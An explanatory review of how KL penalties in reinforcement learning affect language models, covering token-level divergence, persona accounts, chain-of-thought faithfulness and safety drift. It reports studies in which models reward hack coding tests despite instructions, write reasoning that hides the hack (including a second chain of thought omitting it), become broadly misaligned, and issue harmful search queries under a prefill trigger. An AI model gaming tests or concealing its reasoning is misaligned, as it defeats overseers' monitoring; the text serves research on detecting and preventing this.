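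In RLVR, entropy often falls towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that policies can end up with much of their probability on a single output.

The *DAPO* recipe raised the upper clipping limit partly to prevent this. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared upper limits of 1.2 and 1.28 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same training data. At the positions where training had changed the model most, entropy ended up low with the tighter limit and higher with the looser one. But the looser limit also changed the model's predictions at more positions. High entropy is therefore a poor sign that a policy is still close to the base model, since a policy can move away by becoming too varied as well as too narrow.

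A KL penalty does not reliably preserve diversity either. The optimal policy under the penalty can still concentrate on a few responses, and the penalty that Yue and colleagues tried lowered pass@128. They did not measure how much the variety of ordinary writing changed.

### Which tokens a trained model chooses

To find where reinforcement learning had changed a model, Meng and colleagues took responses written by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and calculated the base and trained models' next-token distributions at every position. They compared the two distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each from their midpoint. It is zero for identical distributions and can't exceed 0.69 nats.

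One model was trained with the *DAPO* recipe and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO and tighter limits. In the table, a position is divergent if its divergence is above 0.1.

| Measurement on AIME 2024 | *DAPO* | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, up from 8% for the base model | 45% | 26% |
| Positions with almost no divergence | Over 83% | Over 98% |
| Trained model's first choice is in the base model's top three, at divergent positions | Over 80% | Over 90% |
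| Base model gave that choice a probability below 1%, at divergent positions | About 5% | Almost none |

Even without a KL penalty, the *DAPO* model agreed closely with its base model at most positions. It departed more widely than the model trained with the other recipe, perhaps because it had no penalty, but the recipes also differed in clipping and training data. SFT changed the predictions at many more positions, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce such sparse changes.

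The changes were largest at the start of a response, where the model often chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end. Numbers and operators rarely changed. The DAPO model sometimes changed tokens that the base model had predicted confidently, whereas SimpleRL mostly changed predictions that had been uncertain.

To test whether these few changes explained the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues had the base model write the response but used the trained model's token wherever the two models diverged strongly. With the DAPO model, replacing 7.8% of tokens, or about 280 per response, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to more than 44%. In the opposite test, the trained model wrote the response and the base model supplied about 10% of the tokens. Accuracy fell back to about 8%, although most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable. With SimpleRL, only 38 replacements per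 response were enough to recover the gain, and 29 were enough to remove it.

Some recovery was inevitable, because the swaps occurred exactly where the models differed. The small number of swaps needed is more informative, because it shows that a reasoning model can use most of the base model's predictions and still behave very differently over a whole response.

The total KL over a response can be large even when the trained model chooses only tokens that are likely under the base model. If a 3,600-token response contains 280 choices that the base model would each make 30% of the time and the trained model always makes, the total KL is about 337 nats, though the average is less than 0.1 nats per token. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a practical sign of this distance. Across all the Qwen3 models it tested, agreement among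 the reasoning model's own samples predicted whether its answer was correct better than the base model's probabilities did.

Meng and colleagues found that divergence rose throughout a 200-step *DAPO* run, fastest at the positions that had already changed most. These measurements come from mathematics and science questions. A long agent run, in which the policy also chooses actions, could change it more.

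### Decisions to stop or continue

Actions such as stopping, checking and trying again matter more for goal-directed behaviour than most word choices. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a response into attempts at an answer and decisions about whether to accept each one. They argue that a KL penalty in the reward restrains the attempts far more than the decisions, because it has a term for every token of an attempt but only one for the decision that follows.

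If a base model tries again after 10% of its attempts and reinforcement learning raises this to 99%, each decision adds 2.2 nats of KL. By comparison, a 500-token attempt that drifts by 0.01 nats per token adds 5 nats without any obvious change in behaviour. With a β of 0.1, the penalty for the change in persistence is only 0.22 points per decision, which a better chance of success could easily outweigh. The penalty gives the decision token's log-ratio the same weight as any other token's. Trying again also adds the KL of another attempt.

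In arithmetic experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the model's decisions more than its attempts. This persistence is useful, and a person solving a problem would show it too. It does not establish that the model pursues reward for its own sake.

### Evidence on goal-directed behaviour

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) roughly defines agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. To test anchoring cleanly, researchers could train copies of one base model with the same reward and data but different values of β, then measure whether the copies tried to influence their scores, continued after being told to stop, resisted shutdown or acquired resources they did not need.

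The silent-teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues resembles this design, and its policy used one reward-seeking strategy more under the larger KL budget. But the experiment did not test whether the policy planned ahead, and it gave the policy no opportunity to resist shutdown or seek power.

Marks and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and stopped just before the result. Claude usually preferred one task and disliked the other, and in some cases the disliked task was harmful. A pure predictor should give heads and tails similar probabilities. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model typically did, but Claude gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred. In one version, Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

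This is evidence that post-training affects predictions outside the assistant's replies. It is only weak evidence about anchoring, because the two models differ by all of Claude's post-training, including character training and training to refuse harmful requests. The result could also come from a tendency to avoid harmful text, without any plan to obtain a better task.

### A predictor playing a character

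Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one called the Assistant. On this view, a policy can become less varied and less calibrated while still predicting what a particular character would write, and its goals are that character's goals.

Marks and colleagues cite models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Someone who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious, so the training changes the model's estimate of the character. Similar training did not produce broad malice when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They also cite, as evidence, work showing that an "Assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity associated with the assistant's identity, already exists in base models, where it represents helpful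 human characters.

The account is compatible with the model becoming more than a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues mention studies that found some internal features only in post-trained models, though one study put these at less than 1% of the total. They describe a range of possibilities, from a network that runs the character like an operating system and has no goals of its own to one that has alien goals and uses the character as a mask. They call the latter the "shoggoth" view, after a fictional monster.

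An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Suppose developers reward an assistant for keeping users engaged. The model could learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters wants to keep users engaged. Each reply would look like ordinary character writing, but the router would select characters in ways that increase the reward.

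### Reward-directed computation

Outcome rewards could also produce goal-directed computation that does not depend on a character. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can do this without human text, as it did when networks starting from random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. They expect language models to reuse existing characters because this is an easy way to fit ordinary assistant training, but think much larger post-training runs would give other mechanisms more opportunity to develop. They did not notice the persona account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an informal impression.

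A small KL does not exclude such computation, because KL measures what a policy writes and not, directly, how it chooses the text. If a reward-directed mechanism usually chose the same tokens as the character, it would add little divergence until the two disagreed. Cohen and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues' result that reward-optimal policies tend to preserve their ability to achieve many possible goals. That result concerns optimal policies, so it is weaker evidence about a language model whose training stopped well short of the optimum.

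The sparse token changes are consistent with two explanations. Reinforcement learning might have selected a more careful mathematician from the pretrained model's characters, or it might have built a mechanism that detects decisions that increase reward and leaves the remaining tokens to the pretrained predictor. In both cases, most tokens would already be likely under the pretrained model.

A test could distinguish the persona account from reward-directed computation by putting the character and the reward in conflict. Researchers would train copies of one base model with different values of β, then give them new tasks in which the prompt describes a scoring rule that rewards something their usual character would refuse to do. They would also show the base model examples of the character and give it the same tasks. The persona account would gain support if both the trained copies and the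 base model stayed in character. Reward-directed computation would become more likely if the base model stayed in character but the trained copies followed changes in the scoring rule, and did so more often at lower β.

Training might still have selected a character who cares about scores, since pretraining text contains many such characters. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-4o in which researchers reduced harmful behaviour by suppressing an internal feature that also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Researchers could likewise suppress features for score-seeking characters. If the policy still pursued the score afterwards, and did so while writing as several different characters, a selected persona would be a much less convincing explanation.

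## What the penalty does to the chain of thought

A reward for correct answers does not depend on how a model writes its reasoning, so training can make the reasoning hard to read without lowering the reward. A KL penalty discourages text that the reference model would rarely write, which should help keep the chain of thought readable. However, experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggest that the same penalty can teach a model to leave important steps out of its reasoning.

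### Keeping the reasoning readable

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known case of unreadable reasoning, was trained with a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model about 25 times over 10,400 steps. If the policy were a hundred times as likely as the reference to switch to Chinese at a given point in its reasoning, a penalty with this β, applied as part of the reward, would subtract less than 0.005 points for the switch. After the next replacement, the reference would have the same habit, and the penalty for switching would be close to zero. The run shows that a weak penalty towards a moving reference does not prevent language mixing, but it is not evidence about a stronger penalty or a fixed reference.

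DeepSeek-R1's developers addressed the problem directly by adding the proportion of words in the target language to the reward. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without this reward and remained stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower. The developers also fine-tuned the model on readable examples and removed reasoning with mixed languages or long paragraphs from later training data. These measures target particular faults in the writing, whereas a KL penalty penalizes any departure from the reference model.

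*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models from different training stages switched between Chinese and English while solving 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the results for problems written in Chinese. On problems written in English, none of these models switched more than 0.6% of the time.

| Model | Latest type of training | Problems with a language switch |
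|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with the language reward | 27.1% |

RLVR models generally switched languages most often, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched less often than DeepSeek-R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues think the discrepancy may arise because their tests always took the model's most likely next token instead of sampling. The Qwen base model switched more often than its fine-tuned version, so a penalty towards the fine-tuned model should discourage language mixing more than a penalty towards the base model.

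Li and colleagues also tracked language mixing in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher on average than those in one language, so GRPO would have reinforced the mixing. At step 1,200, mixed responses scored slightly lower. The samples may have been small, since every percentage reported for this run is a multiple of 1/64.

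Language mixing can be useful. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from switching out of Chinese, its accuracy on the Chinese versions of the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination improved. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing increases with task difficulty and occurs mainly in the reasoning, while answers tend to stay in the language of the question. It attributes this to rewards that apply only to the final answer.

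These studies compare different models, training stages or language rewards, and do not isolate the effect of β. The argument that a KL penalty keeps reasoning readable is therefore based mostly on how the penalty works.

Whether the penalty keeps the chain of thought legible also depends on what "legible" means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define the term inconsistently. Some ask whether a person can follow the reasoning, some look for meaningless text, and others test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning to reject bad responses. A penalty that preserves fluent prose could do well on the first two measures and badly on the third if the prose omits the step a checker most needs.

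### Reward hacking behind ordinary reasoning

Developers can look for reward hacking by reading a model's chain of thought, but this works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches what the model does. The UK AISI experiments began as a study of a different problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

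Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this result with open models. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, using β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat on programming problems and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway for most values of β.

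Misalignment was less consistent. Among the prompted runs the researchers highlight, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with no penalty had the highest average rate, 6.4% over six tests. Most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague.

The researchers also noticed that, with a β of 0.02, the larger Olmo model wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack, whereas with a β of zero its reasoning discussed the hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not described this pattern. The smaller Olmo model showed a similar difference, even though its prompt stressed that its reasoning had to match its output. The researchers had made only these two comparisons at this stage and did not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

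In June 2026, UK AISI published *Preliminary investigation*, a follow-up by the same three researchers. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds of the larger Olmo model and one of Qwen-2.5-32B. The starting model could solve fewer than 2% of the problems, so hacking was almost the only way to earn the main reward. A language model then read the responses and judged the reasoning unfaithful if it omitted a hack that the response used or discussed one that the response did not use.

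In all three Olmo seeds, reasoning was less faithful with the KL penalty. For Qwen, the rate of unfaithful reasoning was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The researchers suspect that Qwen's rate was high even without the penalty because its earlier training included correct reasoning on similar problems.

The GPT-OSS models had learned to write two consecutive chains of thought and described the hack in only one of them, so anyone who read just the other would have missed it.

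### The penalty as a reward on reasoning

The UK AISI team explains its results using a framework that Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026. The framework divides the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. They conflict if a chain of thought that scores well on the second part cannot describe the computation needed to score well on the first. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training under this conflict leads to obscure or unfaithful reasoning.

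The UK AISI runs did not explicitly reward the content of the reasoning, only putting it in the right format. But for a fixed policy, a reverse KL penalty is equal on average to subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward at every token, including those in the chain of thought. If the reference model seldom writes about cheating, a policy that often does so will lose reward for it.

Suppose the policy gives each token in a 20-token sentence about the hack ten times the probability that the reference does. The log-ratios add up to 46 nats, so with a β of 0.02 the penalty for the sentence is about 0.9 points, compared with the 4 points available for passing the tests. If the model needs the sentence to find the hack, writing it is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of passing by more than 23 percentage points. A model that can hack equally well without the sentence gains about 0.9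 points by leaving it out.

How the training code applies the penalty may also matter. A penalty on the whole response preserves the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded responses, so when the trained model cheats, its reasoning should be no less faithful than the reference's is when the reference cheats. Suppose the reference mentions cheating in 1% of its responses and goes on to cheat in half of those, and also cheats in one in 10,000 of its other responses. About 98% of its cheating responses then mention the cheating, and the same would be true of the optimal policy.

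The UK AISI runs put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does. This penalty is applied token by token, so a sentence about cheating gets no credit for making the cheating that follows more likely under the reference model. Early in training, the reward may still favour the sentence because it leads to more successful hacks. Once the policy hacks equally often without it, that advantage disappears and the penalty pulls the sentence back towards its original frequency of 1%. The UK AISI experiments did not compare this penalty with one applied to the whole response, so it is unknown whether a whole-response penalty would preserve faithfulness in practice.

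### Tests of the explanation

If pressure on the reasoning tokens causes the problem, removing the penalty from those tokens should help. When the researchers penalised only the output, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half, to about 50%. One sentence in their post describes the penalty in this run as applying only to the reasoning, which would make the result hard to reconcile with their explanation. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the section heading, summary and figure caption all describe a penalty on the output.

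The team also found that the KL divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one that rewarded faithfulness, as expected if the penalty had pulled the reasoning back towards the reference model. The penalty contributed only 2% to 3% of the total loss, but *Ignore the KL Penalty!* had found that even 1% could restrict exploration.

Memorisation probably contributed to the unfaithful reasoning. The same three hacks worked on every problem, so a model could learn to use them without thinking about each task. One reader of the first post reported that when they deleted the entire chain of thought from a released model's responses and had the model continue from there, it still hacked in all 20 samples. This informal test suggests that the hack no longer depended on the reasoning. Memorisation alone does not explain the results, because the Olmo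 models trained without a penalty also learned to hack and continued to mention it.

A model may also write unfaithful reasoning without any KL penalty. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examine the common assumption that RLVR produces reasoning that reliably represents how a model reaches its answer. They measure how much the reasoning tokens affect the final answer and whether a verifier can reach an unambiguous answer from them, and conclude that rewarding correct outcomes guarantees neither causal importance nor verifiability. Qwen's 70% rate without a penalty is consistent with this, as is the unfaithful reasoning that remained when the penalty covered only the output.

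### Rewarding faithfulness

The UK AISI team also tried keeping the KL penalty and subtracting 0.5 points whenever the language-model judge found the reasoning unfaithful. A successful hack still earned 4 points, so hacking remained worthwhile, but a model could avoid the deduction by describing the hack in its reasoning. The reasoning became almost completely faithful.

The same judge supplied the deduction and measured the result, so some of the improvement might come from learning to satisfy that judge. The researchers are also unsure whether training for faithfulness would make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring in other ways. A small deduction was enough here because describing the hack brought no further penalty. If developers punished every hack they found in the reasoning, a model would have a strong incentive to hide its hacks.

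On the tests from the first study, models that described their hacks in their reasoning were misaligned about three times as often as models that hid them. This was true both of models trained without a KL penalty and of the model trained with a penalty and a reward for faithfulness, so the difference seems to be related to faithful reasoning and not simply to the absence of the penalty.

The researchers suggest that a model that reasons about cheating may learn a more general tendency to misbehave, while one that cheats without mentioning it may only have memorised a trick. Alternatively, a judge may recognise misalignment more easily when a model explains itself. Removing the KL penalty might make hacking easier to detect but worsen its effects on the model. Fixing the tasks so that hacks earn no reward would avoid this trade-off.

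### Whether it could happen in other training runs

The proposed mechanism requires a task with an exploit, a model that can use the exploit without written reasoning, and some pressure against describing the exploit. The first condition is realistic, since MacDiarmid and colleagues studied hacks from environments that Anthropic had used in production. The UK AISI team examined the second by testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on four collections of tasks with known exploits. The models could almost always find the exploits without reasoning, although the researchers note that such models would not usually use them.

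The result might differ for a harder exploit. If a model has to work out the hack in writing, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces that writing and can outweigh a small penalty. The UK AISI hacks were easy and worked on every problem, so hidden hacking was more likely than with exploits that need a new plan each time. The follow-up tested only a few seeds, and the team published it as a preliminary report on an online forum. The difference was consistent across those runs, but larger models or more varied tasks could give a different result.

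The third condition is the hardest to assess because closed laboratories do not disclose enough about their training. Pressure on reasoning can come from sources other than a KL penalty, such as entropy bonuses, length penalties or training a model to match another model's token probabilities.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concerns a more direct pressure. In some reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the language models that scored responses could also see the chain of thought. A KL penalty can influence the reasoning even when no grader sees it, so the UK AISI team recommends that companies claiming not to optimise the chain of thought also report whether they use implicit rewards such as this penalty.

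## Whether anchoring preserves safety training

Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests before using reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics, code or tool use. The later training does not reward refusals, so the model may stop refusing such requests. A KL penalty towards the safety-trained model should help preserve the refusals, but it usually applies only to responses to the training prompts, and a set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests.

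Suppose the safety-trained model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, while the policy now refuses it only half the time. Counting only whether the model refuses or complies, the KL for that prompt is about 1.6 nats. If the request were in the training set and complying earned nothing, even a small β would move the policy back toward refusing, because no reward would offset the penalty. But the penalty is computed only on training prompts, so it doesn't include a request outside the training set. Training on other prompts can still change the refusal rate for that request, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

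Whether anchoring preserves safety training also depends on the reference model. In a run that starts from a base model, the penalty pulls the policy towards a model that never learned to refuse.

### A theory of safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, calculated how much the optimum of the penalised objective can differ in safety from the reference model. They divide the possible responses to a prompt into "token paths". Each path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. The optimal policy is the tilted distribution, which weights each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), so its average safety is

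E*[s] = E_ref[s · w] / E_ref[w]

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. The change in safety is therefore

E*[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w]

Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives an exact equality. If success and safety are independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same at every β. This happens, for example, when a mathematics checker gives zero to every response to a harmful request.

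Anchoring does not fully preserve refusals when refusing earns less reward than complying. Suppose a training set includes a borderline request, such as writing a tool that could be used to break into computers. The reference model refuses half the time, earning 0, and completes the task the other half, earning 1. With a KL coefficient β of 0.5, the optimal policy refuses about 12% of the time.

For such cases, Cho and colleagues prove that the change in safety is at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the optimal policy from the reference. In the example, √χ² is 0.76 and the actual change is 0.38. The bound is useful only when χ² is below 1, since a probability cannot change by more than 1. With a pass-or-fail reward and a very small β, χ² is about 9 for a prompt that the reference model solves 10% of the time, so the bound is about 3.

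The theory also assumes that the policy reaches the optimum on every prompt. But the training objective averages only over training prompts, so it gives the same score to two policies that differ only in how they answer harmful requests outside that set. The theory does not model how updates on mathematics problems affect responses to other prompts, which determines which of the two policies training produces.

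### Safety after training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues tested their prediction with 1,418 harmful prompts from five benchmarks. BeaverTails supplied 1,000 of them, and the other four benchmarks covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. One classifier labeled each response as harmful or not, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

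One study compared six models trained with RLVR, and two trained with SFT, with the models they started from. On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points and left the harmfulness score almost unchanged. SFT raised the share by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83.

The results differed by starting model, which these averages don't show. The next table combines the five benchmarks, counting every prompt equally. The "Instruct" models had already been through Qwen's post-training, while the others were base models.

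| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with GRPO, mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
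| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement under RLVR comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with no safety training to lose. All three RLVR runs from Instruct models ended with more harmful responses. The two increases at 7 billion parameters are small enough to be noise. The increase at 32 billion is less likely to be noise, because the rate of harmful responses on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7% and the standard errors were only about 1 point.

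RLVR still did much less damage than SFT to the same 32-billion-parameter model, but the SFT models also learned much more. Their accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 60.0% for one and 53.3% for the other, while the RLVR model reached 16.7%, which is one more correct answer than before. The team's own RLVR runs from Instruct models, which used early stopping, changed accuracy on two easier mathematics benchmarks by at most one percentage point. A longer RLVR run that taught the model more might also do more damage.

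The study cannot show whether the KL penalty helped, because Cho and colleagues did not vary β within either model size or train without a penalty. They used a β of 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. Coefficients this small barely constrain the optimal policy, and the 20-point drop in one Qwen2.5-Math-7B run suggests that the penalty did not preserve behaviour on harmful prompts. For the modest changes in the other runs, training on the policy's own samples is at least as good an explanation as the penalty, since it limited forgetting without any penalty in *RL's Razor*.

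Chen and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty and found little difference in overall forgetting. But their measure averaged two safety datasets with three other tasks, so a loss of 6 points on each safety dataset would leave the average unchanged if the other three scores each rose by 4 points.

### Search agents and the first tokens

Tool use gives a model new ways to act on a harmful request. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer ordinary factual questions with a search engine. The objective included a KL penalty towards a reference model.

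On harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores stayed within a point of their starting models' scores. The trained models often turned the request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of a crime. But when the researchers used a short prompt, or the opening words of the response, to make the models search before they could refuse, the trained models issued a series of harmful queries. Their search safety scores were up to 69.6% lower than those of the starting models under the same conditions.

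Over 200 training steps, accuracy on questions rose while search safety under this trigger fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours queries that closely match the user's request. Such queries help answer factual questions but are dangerous when the request is harmful. A KL penalty computed on factual questions would measure changes only in harmless queries. The experiment covered four models, two algorithms and two search systems, but did not compare values of β, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more of the safety training.

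In the earlier paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, where a model begins to refuse or comply. They proposed a fine-tuning loss that keeps these tokens closer to the safety-trained model than later ones. This applies the anchor most strongly where a small change has the largest effect, but a search agent can write a normal refusal and still act harmfully afterwards. When Yang and colleagues supplied a refusal followed by the start of a search, the trained models still made harmful queries.

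Their own remedy uses a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model to detect harmful searches rather than to compute a KL penalty. They first compared the model's internal activity at the start of harmful and harmless searches to find a direction associated with harmful ones. During training, they ran each response through the frozen copy up to the start of the search and reduced the reward if the copy's activity pointed in that direction.

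This restored search safety to about its original level with little loss of accuracy, although the training data contained only harmless questions. About 10% of these questions for Qwen and 14% for Llama still produced activity on the harmful side, which was enough to affect training. Harmless prompts can therefore help preserve safety if the penalty measures the right property. Yang and colleagues tested the remedy only against the trigger that revealed the problem, so it may not work against other triggers.

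### KL to a safe reference in supervised fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that a stronger anchor can preserve safety comes from supervised fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice, and added a penalty, weighted by a coefficient λ, on the KL divergence from the original model.

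The table averages their results over the four datasets. "Elsewhere" refers to general questions unrelated to the training data, and "in the trained domain" shows how well the model learned the bad behaviour in that data.

| λ | Misaligned elsewhere | Misaligned in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
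| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The KL penalty preserved safe behaviour on general questions, even though the training code computed it only on the fine-tuning data. The original model would rarely give bad medical advice, so learning to give it produced a large KL divergence. Mathematics training does not directly conflict with safety training in this way, so a penalty there might not have the same effect.

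At λ = 0.1, the penalty also prevented much of the intended learning. To test the penalty on harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic in which the usual symbols had new meanings, such as a plus sign for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed symbols. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, as before training. The penalty did not reduce performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

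The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO. Accuracy started at 66% and ended at 91% without a penalty, 88% with a β of 0.1, 78% with 0.3 and 61% with 1. The experiment shows that a strong anchor can lower accuracy in reinforcement learning, but they did not test these models for misalignment, so it does not show whether the anchor prevents it.

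There are other reasons to be careful with these results. The misalignment figures come from single runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. Once the lengths were similar, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back. Anchoring in one training stage may therefore give little protection if the next stage omits it.

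A KL penalty protects whatever the reference model already does well, which may not include safety. *Safety Instincts* (2025) used reinforcement learning as the safety training. With a β of 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its scores fell by 5.6 points on a set of reasoning tasks and by 3.7 on a programming test. With a β of 0.005, the model achieved the best general scores and still resisted 98.3% of attacks.

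### Adding safety data to training

Developers can also put safety examples into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary instruction-following examples to the harmful data, increasing its size by 5%. In the best version, they chose examples that the original model predicted much better than several deliberately misaligned models did, and removed refusals because they had made responses less coherent. The table compares this method with a KL penalty at λ = 0.1, with results again averaged over the four datasets.

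| Model and method | Misaligned elsewhere | Misaligned in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, no defence | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 7B, KL penalty | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 7B, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| 32B, no defence | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| 32B, KL penalty | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| 32B, selected examples | 4.5% | 40.7% |

The selected examples prevented most of the broader misalignment while still letting the model learn from the data. The KL penalty was slightly more protective for the larger model, and models of both sizes gave more coherent responses with it. Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected examples overall because this method interferes less with learning.

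Reinforcement learning can include harmful requests with their own reward. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined about 2,000 harmful and 1,900 harmless safety prompts with 3,000 mathematics problems. A safe response to a harmful prompt earned 1 point. A response to a harmless prompt had to be safe and could not be a refusal, so the model could not score well by refusing everything. Their objective has no KL term. They included the mathematics problems to preserve reasoning, much as safety prompts would preserve refusals in a run that mainly trained mathematics.

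A safety reward can itself have errors. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained in the usual way gave fewer harmful answers but were often still poor at judging whether an answer was safe, and sometimes did worse than random guessing. The researchers therefore first taught the model to assess its own responses, and report that this made it more resistant to unfamiliar attacks after reinforcement learning.

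Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, note that RLHF with a KL penalty does not fully prevent unsafe responses. They keep the KL penalty and subtract another term from the objective, equal to λ times the amount by which average harmfulness exceeds a chosen limit. They prove that this excess is at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With a maximum reward of 10, this guarantee requires λ to be at least 1,000 to keep the excess within 0.01. In practice they use a moderate fixed value. The guarantee also covers only average harmfulness, so individual responses can still be unsafe.

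A simpler combination would be to add harmful prompts without a reward and rely on the KL penalty. In GRPO, only the penalty would act on these prompts, pulling the policy back towards the safety-trained model's refusals. This would close the anchor's main gap, its lack of coverage of harmful prompts, without a safety classifier. It could not improve on the safety-trained model, and it would protect only against requests similar to the added prompts. Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty and the added examples separately, so their results do not show how well the two work together.

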